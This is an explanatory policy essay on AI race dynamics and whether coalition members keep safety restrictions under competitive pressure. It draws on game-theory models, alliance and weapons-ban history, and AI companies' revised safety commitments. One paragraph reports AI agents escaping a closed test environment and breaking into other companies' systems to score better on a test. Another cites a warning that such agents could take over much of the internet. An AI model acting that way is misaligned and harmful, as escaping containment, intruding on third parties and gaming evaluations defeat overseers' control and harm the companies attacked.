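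*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. "Enmity" measures how bad a rival's success would be for a team, from 0 (no worse than the team's own success) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

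Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capability can vary twice as much as safety:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk. In a larger field each team is less likely to win, so it loses less by making its AI unsafe, while a better score is still worth having. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than safety. Then only weak teams make their AI unsafe, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. With five teams that know no team's capability, including their own, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

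Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. A compute coalition merges teams only if its members build their AI together. If they share chips but each runs its own project, the number of teams stays the same.

The finding that knowing about rivals' progress increases the danger depends on teams choosing their safety level only once, so it is weaker evidence against openness between coalition members than it seems. A team that learns a rival is close behind cuts its safety, and no team can respond to what the others do. Coalition members deal with each other for years, so openness can also help them respond to each other's choices.

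*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. If getting ahead of safety research is only slightly dangerous, both firms race. If it is very dangerous, they can keep pace with safety research, and racing at all times is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

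In that middle range, restraint holds only if the detection lag is short enough. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and a firm can hide its progress for a year. By the time its rival notices, the cheating firm has gained a lead worth half a year of work at full speed, which it keeps even if the rival then races too. When the danger is very high, restraint holds at any lag because neither firm wants the lead.

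Detection is not enough if the firms distrust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. When this suspicion is strong, both race until disaster strikes, even if both would have stopped had they known the truth about each other. Faster detection can also backfire at moderate levels of trust, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

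These results are encouraging about relations between members of a compute coalition, who can open their laboratories to one another and have some history of trust. The results are discouraging about the outsider, which by definition doesn't restrict its AI and so resembles the type that never stops. The outsider won't return the members' restraint, so they have to rely on their lead for safety.

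How close the race is also matters, though not in a simple way. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. A more capable version gives the state a better chance of winning but carries a greater risk of a disaster that hurts both states. A state that waits long enough learns to deploy safely, unless the race ends first.

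If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on an unsafe version because it has little other hope of winning. The danger then falls when it catches up and can take more care. A coalition is thus at particular risk when it is modestly behind an outsider it hates. The same reasoning applies to the outsider, so a coalition with a modest lead may push the outsider into recklessness that a larger lead would discourage.

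Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, in the safest outcome the states can settle on, the laggard stays out as long as the chance that its most powerful version of the technology causes a disaster is above 17%. If researchers reduce that risk from 18% to 16%, the laggard starts deploying and the overall danger goes up. Larger improvements reduce the overall danger. A coalition that publishes every small safety advance could therefore persuade a hesitant member, or the outsider, that deploying is now safe enough to take the risk.

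### Promises with penalties

In all these races, the competitors make no promises to each other. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let teams promise to develop safely and punish those that break the promise. In each round, a team develops either safely, which is slower and costs money, or unsafely, which is faster but may cause a disaster that makes it lose its winnings. Over time, teams copy whichever strategies have done best.

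When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the outcome in the model depends on the chance of disaster. Above 78%, teams choose safety without any pressure. Between 33% and 78%, teams would be better off if everyone worked safely, but unsafe teams do better individually, so others copy them. Below 33%, the gains from speed outweigh the losses, and punishing every unsafe team leaves the group worse off. These cut-offs are so high because the model assumes a disaster harms only the team that took the risk, so they don't show that a 30% risk to every country would be acceptable.

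Before each race, two teams can promise each other to be safe. The promise counts only if both make it, and a team that refuses can work unsafely without a penalty. If a team breaks its promise, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down, but a partner that punishes also slows itself. Han and colleagues find that, with either kind of punishment, such promises greatly increase safety in the middle range of risk and do less damage than blanket penalties in the low range.

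Two of the strategies in the model would be familiar in a coalition. Some teams promise to be safe and then secretly loosen their restrictions. Others keep their promises but leave the punishing to someone else. An institution solves the second problem, since no single team has to bear the burden of enforcement. It would matter even more if an outsider were in the race, which the model leaves out. Punishing a cheating ally would slow both the punisher and the cheater and so help the outsider, so peers would probably hesitate to punish when the race was close.

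A penalty also has to be likely enough to deter cheating. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a version of this race with many teams, in which unsafe developers may be caught and lose their income for the round. Suppose four of five teams are safe and the fifth is unsafe but 1.5 times as fast. The fast team gets 27% of the market instead of 20%. If it has a 30% chance of being caught, its expected share drops to 19%, so it would do better in that round by staying safe, ignoring what it saves on safety. The prize for winning the race could still make cheating worthwhile.

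### Where the models may be wrong

Members of a real coalition would estimate the risks differently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) cites survey results in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, while the rest gave less. National leaders may well differ as much. In the case where the outsider has caught up, a member that puts the added risk at 10% loosens its restrictions and one that puts it at 30% doesn't, so the least worried member moves first. Sharing evidence about accidents and test results might therefore help the coalition as much as sharing chips.

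The models also treat each state or company as a single decision-maker, but the people who control an AI system may not be those who agreed to restrict it. Stafford and colleagues recall that President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe the authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that someone down the chain of command might do something foolish. An AI company's interests also differ from its government's. In the pacing model by Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, and restraint would be easier if the firm also counted the harm to everyone else. When a government makes a promise on behalf of its companies, those companies have less to lose from an accident than the government does.

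Aarne and Petrie give losing and catastrophe the same value, which they admit is unrealistic, since most states would rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI. They conclude that correcting this makes defection more tempting, which is right for two rivals. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the chance of winning needed to justify a breach drops from 74% to 61%, because a member that gambles on winning has less to lose if it fails. With an outsider the effect is reversed, because the coalition might lose even if no member breaches, and a milder defeat gives members less reason to breach out of fear. In the second row of the first table, the member goes back to staying restricted once losing is worth more than about 0.55.

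Roussel and colleagues go further and allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of victory. If both sides fear catastrophe enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they fear it less, both may be willing to pause, but only if each trusts the other to do so, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. The last case is the most worrying for a leading coalition, because its own caution gives the outsider a chance to take the lead.

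Winning the race may also bring less than the racers expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build very advanced AI could dominate the rest, since that might take a very large lead, and rivals could steal the model or sabotage the project. When they lower the payoffs for racing to reflect this, racing is no longer better than restraint against a rival that holds back. This weakens the case for racing out of ambition and should also ease some of the fear that drives racing. But they take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race regardless, and a compute coalition would see its outsider as that kind of rival.

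Loosening helps only if it delivers extra capability before the race is decided. The essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, argues that safety measures affect the race too little to matter, and that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If so, a member gives up very little by staying restricted. Suppose loosening raised its chance of winning only from 0.60 to 0.62. The 10% risk of catastrophe would reduce that to about 0.56, which is below 0.60, so the member would do better to keep its restrictions even though the outsider had caught up.

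How quickly a member gains from loosening a restriction depends on the restriction. A developer can cancel an outside review in a day and release its model months earlier. If it left dangerous material out of the training data, it may need a long new training run to add that knowledge. Members under sudden pressure will therefore probably drop reviews and human approvals first. A member that expects to need the slower gains has to start before the outsider catches up, so it may loosen restrictions while the coalition still looks safely ahead.

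## How military allies and treaty members have behaved under threat

In the models above, members loosened their restrictions when they feared losing to the outsider. States have faced similar choices for two centuries, whenever an attack made it risky to keep a promise to an ally or a hostile neighbour made a banned weapon attractive. Researchers have counted how often states kept their promises to fight. Promises not to do something are more like AI restrictions, but the evidence on them comes from a few cases.

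### Abandonment and entrapment

Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes two fears that pull an ally in opposite directions. One is abandonment, when a partner leaves or fails to help. The other is entrapment, when a partner drags the ally into a conflict over interests it shares only in part or not at all. Firm support makes a partner less likely to leave but also gives it less reason to be careful. One of Snyder's examples is Europe from 1904 to 1914. In July 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, partly for fear of losing its last dependable great-power ally, and by early August it was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

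For a member of a compute coalition, abandonment would mean keeping its own restrictions while its partners leave, or while they loosen theirs and keep the gains to themselves. The member would face the outsider with little help and at a disadvantage because of its restrictions. Entrapment would mean sharing a danger that a partner created, such as an accident with an unrestricted system or an outsider that the partner provoked into speeding up.

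In the earlier example, A and C faced both problems when B secretly loosened its restrictions, and pooling chips makes it harder for them to choose between protest and silence. A member that puts most of its chips into a common pool reassures its partners but leaves itself fewer to use if they loosen their restrictions.

Abandonment is easier to find in the historical record than entrapment. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which the United States fought for an ally that an American promise had emboldened to take risks. Alliances did contribute in milder ways to the American wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya, by making the United States worry about its reputation or adopt its allies' interests as its own. This is only modestly reassuring for a compute coalition, because a state can't avoid the consequences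 of an ally's AI accident by staying out, as it can with a war.

### How often allies kept their promises in war

Researchers measure alliance reliability by finding wars that triggered an alliance treaty and checking whether the allies did what they had promised. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, states that the first such studies, in the 1980s, found that allies honoured only 27% and 23% of their alliances. The measure in those studies was simply whether states had joined their allies' wars.

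Leeds, Long and Mitchell compared what states did with what their treaties required in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*. Many treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region, and many don't oblige anyone to fight. A state that promised neutrality, for example, keeps its promise by staying out of the war. By this measure, alliances were reliable 74.5% of the time between 1816 and 1945.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann later applied the same approach to wars up to 2003. Storm reports that they found states kept their alliance commitments 50% of the time, and 41% of the time for defence pacts, which promise help to a member under attack. The fall comes mainly from the later years. Based on Storm's figures, allies honoured about 36 of 59 triggered defence pacts (61%) before 1945 and 6 of 43 (14%) afterwards.

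Much of this collapse may come from the method. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as taking part in a war only if it sends at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100 in battle, so an ally that supplies only weapons, money or naval escorts counts as having broken its promise. By this standard the United States failed all five of its tests after 1945. Two of the five come from the Football War of 1969 between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both and could not have fought for one without fighting the other. Another is the crisis of 1958, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan. American warships escorted Taiwanese supply convoys and the islands did not fall, but Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count the alliance as unfulfilled. The treaty was also vague. Like most American defence treaties of the period, it obliged each party to "act to meet the common danger"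 by its own constitutional processes, without saying how or how much.

The sample is also unrepresentative. Wars tested 53% of the defence alliances that were active before 1945, but only 19% of those active afterwards. Aggressors have good reason to attack alliances that look weak and avoid those that look firm, so the alliances that deter war best never enter the data. NATO is missing for this reason, and because the only time it has invoked its mutual defence clause was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which were not carried out by a state.

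This bias would probably be smaller for a compute coalition, because an AI developer outside the coalition has reason to improve its models whether or not the members look united. Strong and weak coalitions would therefore face much the same test, and the record of tested alliances may understate how reliable a well-made coalition would be. The strict definition of help also makes the record look too pessimistic, since a member that drops one restriction out of five has kept most of its promise.

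The most recent estimate lies between the others. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) use updated data and several coding rules to estimate that members fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two hundred years. They also find lower reliability after 1945, particularly in alliances with more than two members, but trace that result to a small number of closely related cases.

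A two-thirds rate would be poor when the benefit depends on every member. If each of five members had a two-in-three chance of keeping its restrictions under pressure, and they decided independently, all five would keep them only 13% of the time. Real members watch one another, which makes it more likely that all five would keep their restrictions and also more likely that all five would abandon them.

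Choosing members that share a political system may do little to hold a coalition together. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* reports that reliability depends on the strategic situation and on opportunities to renege, not on democracy or shared values. A league of democracies might have other advantages, such as a free press that exposes broken promises, but it could not assume its members would be more loyal.

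### Leaving partners in the middle of a war

The statistics mostly record whether an ally joined a war. A coalition that has worked together for years is more like an alliance already at war, where a tired or frightened member can make a separate peace.

Britain, France and Russia promised one another in September 1914 not to make a separate peace. Russia kept fighting through three years of enormous losses. The Bolsheviks, who took power in November 1917 and had never made the promise, signed an armistice in December and a peace treaty the following March. Romania, which had relied on Russian troops to hold its front, also signed an armistice in December and made peace in May 1918.

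France gave Britain a similar promise in March 1940 and signed an armistice with Germany in June, after the German army had taken Paris. In June 1944 the Finnish president, Risto Ryti, promised Germany that he would not make a separate peace with the Soviet Union, in return for weapons that Finland badly needed. He resigned in August. His successor, Gustaf Mannerheim, did not consider himself bound by the promise, and Finland signed an armistice with the Soviet Union in September.

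These famous cases are not a representative sample, but they fit defection out of fear better than defection out of ambition. Each country left because it was losing or exhausted. In Russia and Finland, a change of leader also gave the state a way out of its promise, as an election or a new chief executive might in a compute coalition. Romania's exit shows how losing a pivotal member can force out another that would have preferred to stay.

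They also point to the danger that a losing member may try to make a deal with the winning outsider. It could offer the outsider its chips in return for access to the outsider's models, and it would get better terms by going early, while its chips still mattered. The earlier calculation left out this option, so a member of a coalition that had fallen far behind kept its restrictions because loosening them would hardly improve its chances.

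### Submarines, bombers and poison gas

Restrictions on weapons are a closer comparison, because a state keeps them by holding back. Between the world wars, governments condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of non-military targets and the use of poison gas. Legro (1994) points out in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* that in 1939 the countries at war wanted all three limits to hold, although they considered each kind of attack militarily significant. The limit on submarine attacks broke down soon after the fighting began, and the limit on bombing lasted somewhat longer before it collapsed completely. Britain and Germany never used gas against each other.

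Accidents strained all three limits. On the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia* against orders, killing more than a hundred people. Germany denied responsibility, then removed its restrictions on submarine attacks one by one over the following months. In August 1940 German aircraft, apparently off course, dropped bombs on central London. British bombers attacked Berlin the next night, and within two weeks Germany was bombing London on purpose.

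In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship secretly carrying mustard gas bombs, accidentally releasing gas that injured hundreds of people. The Allies hid what had happened, and neither side began a gas war.

Legro asks why some accidents led to escalation while others did not, and considers three existing theories:

- **Friction.** Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, held that chance and confusion upset every plan. On this view, unintended escalation is most likely when operations are complex, fighting is intense and information is poor.
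- **The security dilemma.** One state's precautions make another feel less safe. Escalation is likely when striking first brings an advantage, because each side then fears that the other will do so.
- **Traditional organisation theory.** All armed forces want freedom of action and prefer to attack, so they should press to use every weapon they have.

Legro argues that all three explanations predict the events badly. The last would predict that the use of gas would escalate as submarine warfare and bombing did. His own explanation is military culture, a service's beliefs about the best way to fight. If a weapon fits those beliefs, the service blames the enemy for an incident, uses the incident for propaganda and stresses the advantages of escalation, but if the weapon doesn't fit, the service plays the incident down, accepts that it was an accident and rejects proposals to exploit it.

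This matches the three outcomes fairly well. Germany's submarine commander, Karl Dönitz, had built his plans around attacks on merchant shipping, and the leaders of the British air force saw bombing the enemy's homeland as its main purpose. Neither army had made gas central to its plans.

Fear of retaliation is the most obvious rival explanation, and it accounts for two of the three cases. Britain and Germany could both have used gas on a large scale, so either could have retaliated against a gas attack. Britain depended on imports by sea far more than Germany did, so it could not retaliate in kind against submarine attacks. The explanation also fits Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia and Japan's in China, both against opponents who had little means of retaliating. But it does not explain bombing, since both Britain and Germany had bombers and vulnerable cities.

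Culture fits all three cases, though a flexible idea is easy to fit to events after the fact. Culture may also partly reflect circumstances. Germany had the weaker surface fleet, so its navy had good reason to believe in submarines.

If Legro is right, how a coalition's members respond to an incident will depend on what their own engineers and officers already wanted. Suppose one member releases a model without the agreed outside review because somebody misread the rules. A partner whose staff value the reviews will probably accept an apology, but one whose staff have long considered them a waste of time may treat the mistake as proof that nobody keeps the terms.

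### Five exits from the landmine ban

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. It came into force in 1999, and no member left for 26 years. Then five members gave notice within two months that they were withdrawing. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and Russia, which never joined the convention, had laid vast numbers of mines in Ukraine.

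The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal in a joint statement on 18 March 2025. They argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their armed forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend the region. Finland's government announced on 1 April that it would do the same. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo called Russia a long-term danger to all of Europe.

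| Country | Parliament's vote in 2025 | Notice to the United Nations | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 8 May | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 25 June (lower house) | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

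The votes were not close. Finland's parliament approved withdrawal by 157 to 18, and the lower house in Poland by 413 to 15.

Article 20 of the convention gives every member the right to leave. The member must notify the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and explain its reasons in full. The withdrawal takes effect six months later. If the member is in an armed conflict at that point, it remains bound until the conflict ends.

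That last condition is meant to stop members from leaving when they most want the weapon, but it did not keep Ukraine in compliance. Ukraine could not lawfully withdraw during the war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention's operation, a step the text does not provide for.

Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the mine ban convention. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision and warned that weakening the ban would reduce the stigma attached to mines and make it easier for fighters around the world to use them again. No other NATO member gave notice of withdrawal in 2025. The United States had never joined, so 26 of the alliance's 32 members remained in the convention.

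It is hard to say whether one exit prompted the next. The four ministers coordinated their countries' exits rather than following one another. Finland's announcement came only two weeks later, but its government had begun reviewing its membership in late 2024. All five countries were responding to the same threat and could have made similar decisions independently. The joint announcement probably affected the timing and made leaving less embarrassing for each of them. If exits alone prompted other exits, some members far from Russia would probably have left too, but none did in 2025.

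Lithuania had already left a similar treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Some of these bombs fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave in July 2024, the government gave notice on 6 September, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. No state had left the convention before. Lithuania's ministers argued that the country needed every effective means of defence, and both sides had used cluster munitions in the war in Ukraine.

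Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the cluster munitions convention, so Lithuania had been following a restriction that neither its likely enemy nor its closest allies accepted. Lithuania's departure from the convention may have made it easier for countries to leave the landmine treaty eight months later, by showing that a NATO member could leave a humanitarian weapons treaty with few diplomatic consequences.

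### Why some limits held and others broke

Exposure to a threat explains much of why countries left the landmine ban. The five that left are among the countries that have raised their military spending most since 2022. Exposure isn't enough on its own, since Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the ban. But Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, while Finland's is more than 1,300, and a state with a long land border and a small army has more use for mines.

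Military value also matters, but it alone doesn't explain why some restrictions held and others didn't. In 1939 governments considered gas important enough to prepare for it on a large scale, but they still held back from using it. Each state's decision depended on how much it expected to gain after its enemy responded. A German gas attack would have invited a British one. Finland risked no such reply by leaving the landmine ban, because Russia had never accepted the ban and was already using mines.

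AI restrictions meant to keep members safe in a race with an outsider resemble the landmine ban more than the limit on gas, in that the outsider is not restraining itself in return. A member that loosens its restrictions therefore does not lose any restraint by the outsider. The coalition itself has to give members reasons to hold back, through what they gain from one another or what they would lose by leaving.

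Giving members a legal way to leave a treaty seems to affect how they defect more than whether they do. Germany accepted the 1936 rules on submarine warfare, which had no time limit, and then broke them. The landmine convention allowed members to leave, and five did so after public debates and months of notice. An announced withdrawal is usually better for the remaining partners than a secret breach because they can prepare for it. Ukraine's suspension of the landmine convention suggests that barring withdrawal in an emergency may only lead a desperate member to find another way out of its obligations.

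### How AI restrictions differ from weapons bans

The open withdrawals from the landmine ban are weak evidence that AI developers would leave a safety coalition openly, because developers can hide a breach more easily. Members of the Ottawa Convention report their stocks and destroy them, and Finland had destroyed more than a million mines by the end of 2015. A state that changes its mind has to buy or build new mines, which takes time and attracts attention. A developer can drop a safety review or switch off a filter without other members seeing the change, so staying in and cheating looks better than leaving.

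AI also changes faster than mines do. A treaty on mines can require six months' notice of withdrawal because mines hardly improve in that time. At the rate reported by Stanford HAI, the world's AI compute grows by about 80% in six months. A member under pressure might not want to wait that long, and its partners would need longer to replace the data centres they were losing. A restriction can also become obsolete while everybody still obeys it, if developers find a more dangerous method that its wording doesn't cover.

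The last difference favours the coalition, because an AI restriction also protects the member that keeps it. A system that escapes control may do its first damage at home. Gas carried a little of the same risk, since a change of wind could blow it back over the troops who released it. The landmine ban mainly protects civilians, including people who walk over old battlefields decades later, and a government expecting an invasion may decide that its own civilians are safer with mines on the border. How much the difference helps depends on whether a member's leaders believe in the danger from AI. Leaders who doubt it will see the restriction much as the Baltic governments came to see the landmine ban, as a sacrifice their opponent has not made.

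## How AI companies and governments have treated safety commitments under pressure

An AI company can change most of its safety promises by publishing a new version of its own policy, whereas the countries that left the landmine ban had to give their partners six months' notice and explain their reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic have revised their promises since 2025 to take competitors into account, and the US Defense Department punished Anthropic in 2026 for keeping limits on military use. Several companies also began trying to hold back together in July 2026.

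These companies were competitors that had not pooled their compute, and they mostly made their promises to the public. When one of them loosens its restrictions, the others face a stronger rival rather than gain a stronger ally. Their record is therefore better evidence of how pressure affects a single developer than of how partners would treat one another.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a voluntary set of rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they need. In April 2025 the company added a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also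 have to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it looks. If a rival has already released a model that helps anyone carry out a cyberattack, a second model with the same ability adds little danger, because attackers already have the first. OpenAI could therefore loosen its safeguards considerably and still meet the condition. This argument doesn't work for accidents, because two systems that might escape human control are about twice as dangerous as one. Applied honestly, the clause would allow looser safeguards against misuse more often than against loss of control.

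The clause also applies only after the rival has released its system. In the models discussed earlier, members loosened their restrictions because they feared what the outsider might soon do. The clause does not allow OpenAI to loosen its restrictions for that reason.

OpenAI has kept the framework since then. In a May 2026 document on how it meets Californian and European law, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The clause requires a public announcement, so OpenAI could not use it quietly without breaking its own policy. According to Fortune (2025), another part of the 2025 revision immediately made it voluntary rather than mandatory to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

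Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old version defined capability levels and the safety and security measures each required, and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it fell short. Semafor describes the rule as a binary trigger, which left the company no room for judgement once a model had reached a given capability level. Anthropic dropped the pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

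Anthropic named competition as a reason. In its policy, quoted by PC Gamer, the company warned that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

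This is the argument from fear in the earlier model. Anthropic said openly what a coalition member might hide, so the case is unusually good evidence that competition can lead a company to break a safety promise. The danger that resulted is less clear, because Anthropic gave up a promise about future models and did not announce that it was about to train one its old rules would have stopped.

Other parts of the revision have little to do with loosening the policy. When it announced the revision, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned the policy's strengths and shortcomings from two years of experience and wanted more transparency and accountability. The new version requires risk reports and provides for outside experts to review them. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, the power to request such a review and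 approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still had an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Critics disagree about how serious the retreat was. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the *Wall Street Journal* oversimplified when it described a retreat under competitive pressure, but he doesn't call the description wrong. He adds that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless.

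The old pledge caused trouble partly because it was unconditional. If Anthropic had originally promised to pause only when its competitors did, it would have had nothing to take back. A conditional promise is easier to keep but gives partners less. If two developers each promise to pause if the other does, both can keep their word forever without either pausing. A coalition that relies on conditional promises therefore has to decide who pauses first, or have everyone pause on the same day.

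### A customer that can punish a refusal

Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed about how the military could use finished models, not about how carefully Anthropic trained them. The military wanted looser limits, but Anthropic refused to allow its technology to be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

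According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had turned down. Nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging the two companies to resist.

The employees had identified the weak point, which is that a customer needs only one supplier to agree. If three suppliers each had an 80% chance of refusing, and they decided independently, all three would refuse only 51% of the time. With five suppliers, all would refuse 33% of the time. When one accepts, the others have lost the business without preventing the use they objected to.

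In the same year, Anthropic gave up its pause pledge but kept its two limits on military use. This may be because pausing would have threatened its place among the leading developers, while the two limits lost it a customer and the government's goodwill but did not make its models less capable. If so, coalition members will keep restrictions on use more reliably than restrictions on capability, at least when the pressure comes from a rival.

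Relations with the government remained uneasy afterwards, though it did not always push for fewer limits. In June 2026, months after punishing a developer for having too many limits, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's as well, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

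Both kinds of intervention are expensive for a developer. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. If that period lasts four months, a twenty-day suspension removes a sixth of it.

The United States, which pressed a company to loosen its limits, would also be the pivotal member of a coalition of democracies, so the other members could hardly threaten to expel it. They could try to write limits on military use into the terms before pooling their chips, while the United States still had something to gain from their agreement.

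### Asking for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which later had 1,386 signatories. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

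*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so signing committed a company to very little, which may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

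Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The signatories' account is more hopeful. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down *unilaterally*, so each might still slow down if the others did. In that case, the companies and countries mainly lack a way to trust one another, and the tools the signatories asked for could help.

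A week earlier, on 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training. No promise had brought about such a pause, but the incident shows that a leading developer can stop training on its own and under full competition, at least for a while, when the danger has become concrete.

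The same incident convinced Amodei that the industry had to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computers. His other reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether the company keeps its commitments.
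2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination under the second step would be legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competitors that agree to limit what they develop can violate competition law. The plan went further than the alliance of like-minded democracies that The Decoder says he favoured in June.

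By that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was also in favour. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. Parekh summarises the response of the US and Chinese governments as "pass".

The companies agreed quickly partly because they gave up nothing by agreeing. OpenAI did make one sacrifice when Altman said that it would postpone selling its shares to the public until it "could make confident safety decisions". But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the company was at the same time seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

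China did not join the call, but the two governments worked on a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In his later essay, Amodei praised the White House for the steps it took towards this in September. A hotline can help each country learn of accidents in the other sooner, but it doesn't restrict what either builds.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump has chosen to replace "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train or deploy the most advanced models:

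1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also make sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
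4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

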